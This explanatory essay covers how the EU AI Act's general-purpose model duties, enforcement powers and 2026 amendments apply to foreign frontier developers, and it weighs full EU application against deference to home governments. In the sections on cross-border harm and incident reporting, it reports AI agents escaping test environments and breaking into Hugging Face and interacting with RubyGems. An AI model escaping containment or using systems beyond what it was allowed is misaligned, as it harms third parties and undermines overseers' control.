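# The EU AI Act and the laws of other countries: overlapping duties, conflicts and mutual recognition for frontier AI developers

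## What the EU AI Act requires of developers based outside Europe

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. EU legislators decided to cover these models only after ChatGPT launched in 2022, as the Euronews journalist Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*. The chapter's heaviest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

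Most of the companies that train such models are based in the United States or China, and they also answer to governments there. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. People disagree about how these laws should fit together. Some think anyone who supplies the European market must obey European law in full. Others think a developer should answer first to its own government, and still others want governments to accept each other's tests and reports. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the EU requires and when.

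### How a Californian company comes under the Act

The Act's model rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Article 2 therefore covers a company that trains a large language model in California and sells access to customers in France, even if it has no European office and its servers are in Oregon.

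The Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The means of supply does not matter. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the model rules, counts software packages, cloud services and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The Californian company sells through an API, so it becomes a provider when it opens that API to French customers.

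According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the rules also apply when a company integrates its model into an AI system, or uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that offers Europeans a chatbot built on its own model is therefore a model provider, even if it never sells the model itself. Models used only for research or prototyping before release fall outside the definition, though it is less clear how far that exemption covers testing abroad.

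A company can also become a provider by modifying someone else's model. According to Quinn Emanuel, the Commission's rule of thumb is that the modifier probably counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is very high for most firms that adapt an existing model to their own trade.

Article 2 also covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the provider never offered the system there. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of one piece of AI-generated content that someone makes in the United States and shares on social media in Europe. The Commission has since written that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself, but Slaughter and May find it unclear how a provider would prove that the use was incidental.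 The Act's rules for models, by contrast, apply only to developers that put their models on the EU market.

### The first deadline can fall before training begins

The Act sorts models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class with systemic risk.

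The developer must report this itself. *Article 52* gives it two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second date will usually come first. Suppose the Californian company plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 90 days. The run would cross the threshold on day 30, which would make the deadline day 44. But the company reserved its chips months earlier and knew from its plan that the run would cross the threshold, so the two weeks arguably started when it settled the plan and may have ended before training began. Quinn Emanuel likewise says that a provider that can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold must notify before it trains. The Commission may therefore learn of a training run in the United States long before the model is on sale in Europe.

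With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The guidelines advise supporting this with actual or forecast benchmark results and details such as the architecture and number of parameters. The Commission can reject the argument, and Quinn Emanuel note that the duties apply while the Commission considers it. The Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified, or one below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of registered users. A provider can request a reassessment six months after a designation but must give new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

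Compute is a rough measure of danger, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. Slaughter and May think the threshold may prove both too wide and too narrow. Ordinary progress will push more and more models over it. It can also miss capable models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", because the guidelines do not count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. A foreign developer could sell a very capable distilled model in Europe and face only the basic duties, unless the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

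### A representative in the EU and a file of documents

Before the model goes on sale, the company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. This duty, in Article 54, applies only to providers based outside the EU. According to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, a paraphrase by the compliance vendor The Art of Service, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its other duties. It then keeps a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model's release.

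The role of authorised representative carries some risk for both sides. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may deal with the representative instead of the provider. Under the wording in RGPD's *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, a representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. Slaughter and May say this goes well beyond acting as a mailbox. The role also affects developers whose home governments restrict the export of technical information, because a description of how the company trained and tested its model must be kept in the EU from the first day of sale, before any official has requested it.

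What goes into the file is the subject of Article 53. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* contains four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
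- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Officials who receive the documentation must treat trade secrets in it as confidential under Article 78.

The copyright duty can apply to models trained outside Europe. EU law lets rights holders reserve their works against text and data mining, and the provider's policy must include a way to identify and respect those reservations. If the Californian company copied French newspapers onto its American servers, it would still need a policy for honouring the newspapers' reservations to sell in France, even if an American court would call the copying fair use. Slaughter and May list this extraterritorial reach among the controversies over the model rules. The duty is a burden, but the company can comply with both legal systems, because American law does not require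 the copying, even if it permits it.

Developers who publish their models under a free and open-source licence, with the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties in the list and do not need a representative. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk. Quinn Emanuel says that a licence which restricts distribution, or requires payment for commercial use, does not qualify. All of these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but a provider whose model was already on the market by then has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

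### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

If the Californian model crosses the threshold, *Article 55* imposes four more duties on the company. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". It must track and report serious incidents. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

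The phrase "at Union level" limits which harms count but not where the company has to act. The risks may arise from the model's development, which takes place in California, as well as from its sale or use. The physical infrastructure is the data centre in Oregon. The harms named in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Several of these are also national-security subjects in the developer's home country, where the government may hold its own test results and want to keep them secret.

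The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, provides that detail and offers one accepted way of complying. Its twelve commitments are divided into three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Quinn Emanuel's list of the evaluation methods that the Code accepts includes red-teaming (organised attempts to break a model's safeguards), studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task, and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which stand in for tests whose content is secret. The drafters included some allowance, through these proxy evaluations, for the limits that security law can place on testing.

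### How quickly a developer must report an incident

For serious incidents the Act itself sets no number of days. The provider must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code turns this into a timetable. A summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives a range of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Within that range the Code fixes the deadline by type of harm, counted from the moment the developer learns of its model's involvement:

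| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report can be short, since few companies understand an incident after two days. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Together, the reports should give the authorities a timeline, the harm and the people it affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and an analysis of the root cause. The company keeps its records for at least five years. If an incident kills someone and takes twelve weeks to resolve, the developer would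 send its first report by day 10, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report up to about twenty weeks after it learned of the model's role.

### Signing the Code, or finding another way

Quinn Emanuel lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act still binds developers that do not sign, but they cannot use the code to show compliance. Articles 53 and 55 both require them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

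In practice, a non-signatory has to design its own procedure for each duty and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. Meta, for instance, is not bound by the Code's two-day deadline for reporting critical infrastructure incidents, but it must still report without undue delay. If it took three weeks, which is longer than any deadline in the Code, it would need to explain why that was still prompt. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects the Commission to examine non-signatories more closely than signatories.

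Signing the Code gives developers limited protection. Slaughter and May point out that, by its own terms, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that in many places it appears to go further than the Act. They expect it to become a framework for discussions with the regulator, in which signatories enjoy more goodwill. The only benefit with a firm basis in law is that the Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

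### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For the first year these duties applied without any penalty behind them. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91, it may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance (legal text reproduced in Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). The AI Office may first open an informal "structured dialogue". A panel of 60 independent scientists can also prompt a request.

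If documents do not provide enough information, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, and outside experts can help. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Giving this access is a much bigger step for a foreign developer than sending documents, because it lets European officials or their contractors probe a model whose dangerous capabilities may interest the developer's own government.

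Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (ai-act-law.eu). It may request that a provider reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can avoid such a request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue.

The European Commission can fine providers that breach these duties. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in sales could face a fine of up to €600 million, even if only a small part of those sales came from Europe. Before it decides, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice of the European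 Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, fails to carry out an Article 93 measure, or fails to give access for an evaluation. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for withholding documents even if the model turns out to be harmless. The article contains no exception for a provider whose own government forbade it to hand the documents over. Such a provider could argue that it was neither intentional nor negligent, or that a fine would be disproportionate, but it would have to persuade the Commission or the Court.

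The AI Office, which holds these powers, is small for the task. Bertuzzi reports that it competes with private companies for scarce technical staff, and that the Commission is turning to its scientific panel and to specialist AI safety firms for help. The office will therefore probably rely heavily on what developers send it.

The first general round of requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, fits this pattern. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose AI (GPAI) and as posing systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of models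 with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler founded a firm that acts as representative for foreign providers, so he has seen the process from inside but also has an interest in companies taking it seriously. If his account is right, the AI Office uses the Code to assess even providers who did not sign it.

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU procedure, that term often means that a company may decline to answer, but that any answer it gives must be correct. Article 101 makes no exception for simple requests to model providers. It lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request as a ground for a fine, so a developer would be unwise to treat the letters as optional.

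### What the 2026 amending law changed

Six days before enforcement began, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the rules for AI models. It left Articles 51 to 55, 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged, so the Californian company's duties, deadlines and maximum fine stay the same.

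The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through a legal act. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble to the omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, which supports Slaughter and May's caution about signing.

The second, larger change gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A chatbot from the Californian company is such a system. For these systems, the AI Office can order access and explanations, require a company to preserve data, make commitments binding and impose daily penalties. It can also inspect business premises, but only those "located in the Union". It cannot inspect the company's laboratory in California, so for anything kept there it relies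 on orders backed by the threat of fines.

The omnibus also addresses duplicated duties, but only within EU law. For example, the Commission can lift AI Act requirements for certain high-risk systems where European product-safety rules already provide matching requirements that protect people as well as the AI Act does. There is no equivalent relief for a model provider that has already filed a similar report with the authorities in California or China.

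### Four terms for how two countries' laws can meet

Two laws *overlap* when they require similar things and a developer can obey both, at extra expense. For example, an American living in Paris may have to file tax returns in both France and the United States, and pay an accountant for each.

A *true conflict* exists when obeying one country's law makes it impossible to obey another's. A bank faces one if a foreign court orders it to hand over a customer's records that its home country's secrecy law forbids it to disclose.

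*Mutual recognition* is an agreement between governments to accept each other's tests, reports or rules in place of their own. Driving licences work this way in the EU, so someone who passed the test in Spain can drive in Germany without taking another.

*Comity* is the restraint that courts and regulators show towards another state's laws and interests, usually without a treaty requiring it. For example, a judge may pause a divorce case because a court in another country is already hearing it.

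## The view that whoever supplies the European market must follow European law in full

Some officials, lawmakers and campaigners hold that a developer who sells in the EU should meet every duty in the AI Act, whatever its home government already requires. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, takes this position, as does Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on it. He and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated the Act for the member states' governments, wrote to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei and Artigas, 2025), they asked her for a "clear, concrete and strong" text and urged her to reject anything weaker.

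Civil-society groups have made the same case. In July 2025, EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), signed by 52 organisations, academics and experts, opposed any delay or reopening of the Act. In November 2026, three nonprofits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for strict enforcement.

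### The same rules for foreign and European suppliers

European product law applies to products sold in Europe, wherever they were made. A toy from Shenzhen must meet the same safety rules as a toy from Nuremberg before a shop in Lyon can stock it. The AI Act follows this principle. Its preamble, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 21 Application to providers and deployers*, gives two reasons for treating providers alike wherever they are established: a level playing field and effective protection of people's rights. On this reasoning, the Californian company from the previous section accepted French and European rules when it chose to sell in France.

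The principle also protects foreign developers, because the Commission is not allowed to hold them to a higher standard than European ones. Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Only foreign providers must appoint a representative, but this gives the AI Office someone in the EU to deal with, as it already has when a provider is based in Paris.

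The comparison with toys is imperfect because an inspector can examine a finished toy, while the duties for AI models begin much earlier. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that the duties for an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Much of that time passes in a foreign laboratory before anyone in Europe can buy the model. Supporters can answer that choices made during training largely determine how safe the model is when it goes on sale. That answer is convincing for safety testing, but less so for a model that the developer never releases.

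Equal treatment also matters for competition. Suppose Mistral, a French developer, and the Californian company each offer a model with systemic risk to the same bank. If reporting to California exempted the Californian company, Mistral alone would have to pay for European risk assessments and open its model to the Commission, which would give it a reason to move its headquarters abroad. The exemption would cover most of the market, since the companies subject to the Act are overwhelmingly non-European, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* points out.

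This argument rules out an exemption for foreign suppliers, but it doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, because the EU could also treat everyone equally by relaxing the rules for everyone. Equal rules also wouldn't give Europe a leading developer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who follows the Act, told The Next Web that Europe still lacks "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

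### Harm in Europe and gaps in the law at home

A developer's mistake in one country can hurt people in another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei complained after the break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Virkkunen has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their recent incidents affected the EU, as Uuk reports. American officials answer to American voters and may have little reason to look for victims in Europe.

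Cross-border harm is a good reason for the EU to receive information and have the power to act on it. It is a weaker reason to require a separate European version of every report, because a copy of a thorough American report might serve just as well. It also supports a wider law than the one the EU has. An AI agent can attack a server in Lyon even if its developer sells nothing in Europe, and a rule based on sales would not cover that developer.

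Supporters add that no home government yet imposes duties as wide as Europe's, so deferring to one would leave a gap. The AI Act covers testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity and copyright, and gives officials the right to examine the model. The US government resists international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, as Virkkunen acknowledged in remarks summarised in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Even if passed, the bill would cover only a small part of what the AI Act does.

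Some American developers want more regulation than they have. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025. The comparison is fair for evaluation, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act do not provide an antitrust waiver. Still, Amodei would have had little reason to ask for outside evaluators if American law already required them. The argument from gaps in American law could weaken quickly, though, if Congress or the states passed broader laws.

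### What full application means for reports and requests

Suppose thieves steal the weights of the Californian company's model, and the company tells the state authorities the next day. It must still report the theft to the AI Office, under the Code of Practice within five days of learning of it. The company may reuse the text of its state report, but the Act has no provision that lets a filing with state or federal authorities in the US replace the report to the AI Office.

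OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company's work with CAISI and AISI, the American and British government bodies that test advanced models. OpenAI can offer the test results as evidence, but the Commission decides whether they satisfy Article 55.

According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required on an incident in May 2026. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. If OpenAI must follow European law in full, telling an American authority about the incident would not have excused the omission.

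Even where the Act applies in full, the European Commission starts with technical talks with providers rather than penalties. It calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. A formal request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the provider or its representative must supply the information.

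Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing is "finable on its own". The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the safety rules, because a developer with something to hide would stay silent if the fine for silence were lower than the fine for a proven breach.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin reports. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January.

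### A small office with a large task

Applying European law in full means little if nobody can enforce it. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. The whole AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Commission figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press story, presented the extra staff as a team already launched, but according to Soares the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

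Even with them, the Office would fall well short of what some of its supporters want. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In May 2026, Benifei and four other members of the Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. One of the four, German conservative Axel Voss, later said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Some of the sharpest criticism of the Office's size and performance therefore comes from lawmakers who want it to do more.

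They propose hiring more people and, until then, choosing targets carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organise an open letter on enforcement in July 2026, would focus enforcement on the few providers with the most capable models. Touzet also wants the Office to act early, and told Soares that its conduct in the first six months would probably "set the tone for years".

The Office can also learn from whistleblowers at AI companies and from firms that build on a provider's model, because the European Commission has opened a confidential channel for each group. A tip from an engineer could save the Office's small team months of searching.

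Christoph sees an advantage in having one enforcer. Splitting enforcement of Europe's data-protection law among 27 countries' authorities, some of them understaffed, has slowed it. The Commission itself enforces the AI Act's rules for models, and it also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. Its early cases under that law led to no fines within the first year, but Christoph says they persuaded platforms to take their duties more seriously.

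A small office can therefore probably make a handful of large companies answer its questions, but checking the answers is harder. The November letter concedes that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and it calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission could receive a complete file and still not know whether it was accurate. Exempting foreign developers would not solve this unless their home governments checked the same claims and shared what they found.

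### Delayed and withheld releases

Developers can also respond to European law by keeping products out of Europe. Several did so, or released them late, in 2025:

- Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch. It had blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms.
- Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025. It had put the launch on hold the year before, after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts.
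- Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models.

The pattern continued into 2026, when a study blamed data-protection rules for slower releases of language models, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). Regulators also had to wait months for access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the Commission had sought to examine, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

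These delays harm European users and companies that build on the models, but they are poor evidence against applying the AI Act to foreign developers. All three cases from 2025 came before the Act's duties for models began that August. Apple's and Meta's assistants were delayed by competition and data-protection law, which would have applied even if the EU had left AI safety entirely to the US government. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June 2026, before the Commission had any power to compel access.

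Leaving would also be expensive. A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion, a fifth of them in Europe, would face a maximum fine of €600 million, or 15% of one year's European sales. If it withdrew, it would lose all of its European sales every year. A developer with few European customers might well stay away. Large developers may also hold back a single product from Europe while they sell the rest there.

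### Do developers apply European practices worldwide?

If developers follow European rules everywhere, the EU's influence extends well beyond its own market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". It can happen because a company finds it cheaper to make one version of a product than two, or because other governments copy the law.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively forecast both kinds of spread for parts of the planned AI Act. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to change their high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. The EU has postponed its rules for those systems, so that part of the forecast remains untested. The proposal they studied had no chapter on general-purpose models.

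Some duties for frontier models are hard to confine to Europe. A developer that protects its weights from theft protects them for customers everywhere, and it would gain little by training a second, less carefully tested model for Americans. Paperwork is easier to confine, because a company can send an incident report only to the AI Office.

OpenAI's account of its own compliance fits this expectation. Its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its safety and security practices align with "emerging legal requirements", including the EU's Code of Practice, and the company describes no separate safety practices for Europe. OpenAI also links a second European code, on transparency, to its plans to label more kinds of AI-generated content, including text.

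It is less clear how much of this Europe caused. OpenAI published the account two days before enforcement began, when it had a strong reason to look cooperative. Its main framework for managing severe risks dates from 2023, before the Act became law, and the company says both codes build on work it had already done. The Code may have turned existing habits into commitments that the Commission can check, which is useful but does not change what the company does. The missing RubyGems report also suggests that a company can endorse the Code and still neglect a duty specific to Europe.

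Other governments have been slower to follow. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times journalists Satariano and Kang reported in September 2026 that the Act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale. They also reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate further, partly because doing so might harm Europe if other countries did not do the same.

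## The view that developers should answer first to their own government

The US government has declined to copy the AI Act, and through 2025 and 2026 it has pressed the EU to regulate American technology companies less strictly. Officials in the Trump administration, Republicans in Congress, some think tanks and some companies believe that an American developer should answer first to American authorities. In a mild version of this view, the EU would regulate how people in Europe use AI and leave the training, testing and security of American models to the US government. In a stronger version, the EU would not regulate American developers at all.

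### Rules that Americans did not vote for

If the Californian company changes its model to satisfy the AI Office, it is unlikely to train a second one for Americans, so people in Ohio would get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the European law behind it. Jack McPherrin of the Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian think tank, wants decisions about American AI to "remain accountable to Americans", as Hackney reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued similarly in July 2025 that the Digital Services Act leads platforms to remove Americans' speech.

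Supporters of the AI Act agree that it affects Americans. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* reports that Mia Hoffman, a researcher at Georgetown University, expects American consumers to benefit from European protections because separate versions of the largest models would cost too much to train. McPherrin considers this effect a loss of self-government.

The democratic argument also applies to Europeans, who cannot vote in American elections. If Washington alone supervised these models, people in Lyon would depend on officials they could not remove. Exporters often follow rules they had no say in. A German carmaker, for example, must meet California's emissions limits to sell cars there. The democratic objection is most convincing where a European duty changes what Americans receive, for example by making a developer retrain its only model, and it is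 weak where the duty is to send the AI Office a report.

### Security agencies at home

American agencies hold secret intelligence about, for example, who is trying to build biological weapons and what help those people still need. The agencies can use this intelligence to judge which of a model's answers would be dangerous. The AI Office has no right to see it, and sending the Office a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities creates one more place from which a spy could steal that account.

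The US government can also act fast. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the Commerce Department issued an order on national-security grounds, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission could not have ordered anything similar, because its powers over model providers began seven weeks later.

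The same order shows why Europeans hesitate to rely on the US government. The order cut off users in Europe, and the Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and concluded that it should depend less on foreign technology. An American agency may know more about a threat but still give little weight to how its decisions affect a hospital in Madrid.

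American agencies' security expertise is a good reason to let them lead on biological weapons or cyberattacks, but the AI Act also covers matters where that expertise is irrelevant, such as whether a developer respected French newspapers' copyright.

### Compliance costs and competition with China

Tanya Nagrath (2026) makes the economic case for this view in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. She writes that of 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%. American companies therefore carry most of the cost of the rules, while their Chinese rivals can spend that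 money on research or on winning customers in Africa and Latin America.

These figures show that the burden falls mainly on Americans, but not that it is heavy. The Act does not make a developer wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the direct burden is mostly staff time for tests, documents and reports. Careful developers would do much of that testing anyway. The duties would slow a company down more if European officials asked for different tests from those it had already run for American officials, or demanded changes late in development.

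The imbalance with China also arises because American developers sell more in Europe than Chinese developers do. A Chinese developer that won a tenth of the European market would owe the same duties as an American one. Until then, an American company can fairly complain that it pays to comply with a regulator that its Chinese competitor rarely deals with. Exempting American developers would remove that complaint, but the French developer Mistral could then make the same complaint about its American competitors.

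### Fines on sales made elsewhere

Nagrath also objects that the Commission calculates fines from worldwide turnover. Most of Microsoft's sales, for example, have nothing to do with AI, and many take place outside Europe. The company had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and in January 2025 it put its AI business at about $13 billion a year, less than 5% of that total. Nagrath cites the Act's highest fine, 7% of turnover, but that rate is for banned uses of AI. The cap for model providers is 3%, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or almost two-thirds of a year's AI revenue.

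The EU bases the cap on worldwide turnover to make the fines a deterrent. If the 3% applied only to Microsoft's AI revenue, the maximum fine would be $390 million, about what the company takes in every twelve hours. The EU also uses worldwide turnover to cap its competition and data-protection fines, including those for European companies. The $8.5 billion is a maximum, and an actual fine could be lower.

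Nagrath's objection is therefore strongest for large companies with many other businesses, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It hardly applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn nearly all their money from AI. The Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate these two companies first.

### Why Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected mainly that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He added that the Code would hold back advanced AI in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on it, a worry that some of those companies had raised themselves.

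The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some independent support, since Slaughter and May read it the same way. The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to assess, because refusing to sign also creates legal uncertainty.

Both of Kaplan's reasons are objections to what the Code asks for, and a French company could have raised them too. Neither is an argument that Meta should answer to Washington instead. Other American developers took nearly the opposite position. OpenAI signed the Code and, according to TechTarget, wrote to California's governor asking the state to align its rules for frontier models with it. Companies seem to care more about facing one set of rules than about which government writes it.

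### What the August 2025 trade statement covered

The US government has used trade talks, legal warnings, visa bans and tariff threats to oppose EU rules. Most of this pressure concerned laws other than the AI Act.

On 21 August 2025 the EU and the United States published the terms of a trade framework in the Trump administration's *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025). Both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". As part of this, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they cause. Both sides also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. AI appears only in a passage on energy and technology purchases, where the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

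The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act do not appear in the framework. The negotiators did name several other EU laws, including those on deforestation, carbon border charges and companies' responsibility for their supply chains, and the EU promised to ease their effects on American businesses. A company arguing that the EU agreed to soften the AI Act can therefore rely only on the vague phrase about digital barriers. In any case, the framework is not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025).

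One of those promises does resemble what American developers want. The EU agreed to work on American concerns about applying its supply-chain law to companies from countries "with relevant high-quality regulations". The US government could ask for the same treatment under the AI Act, but it would have to point to high-quality American AI regulations.

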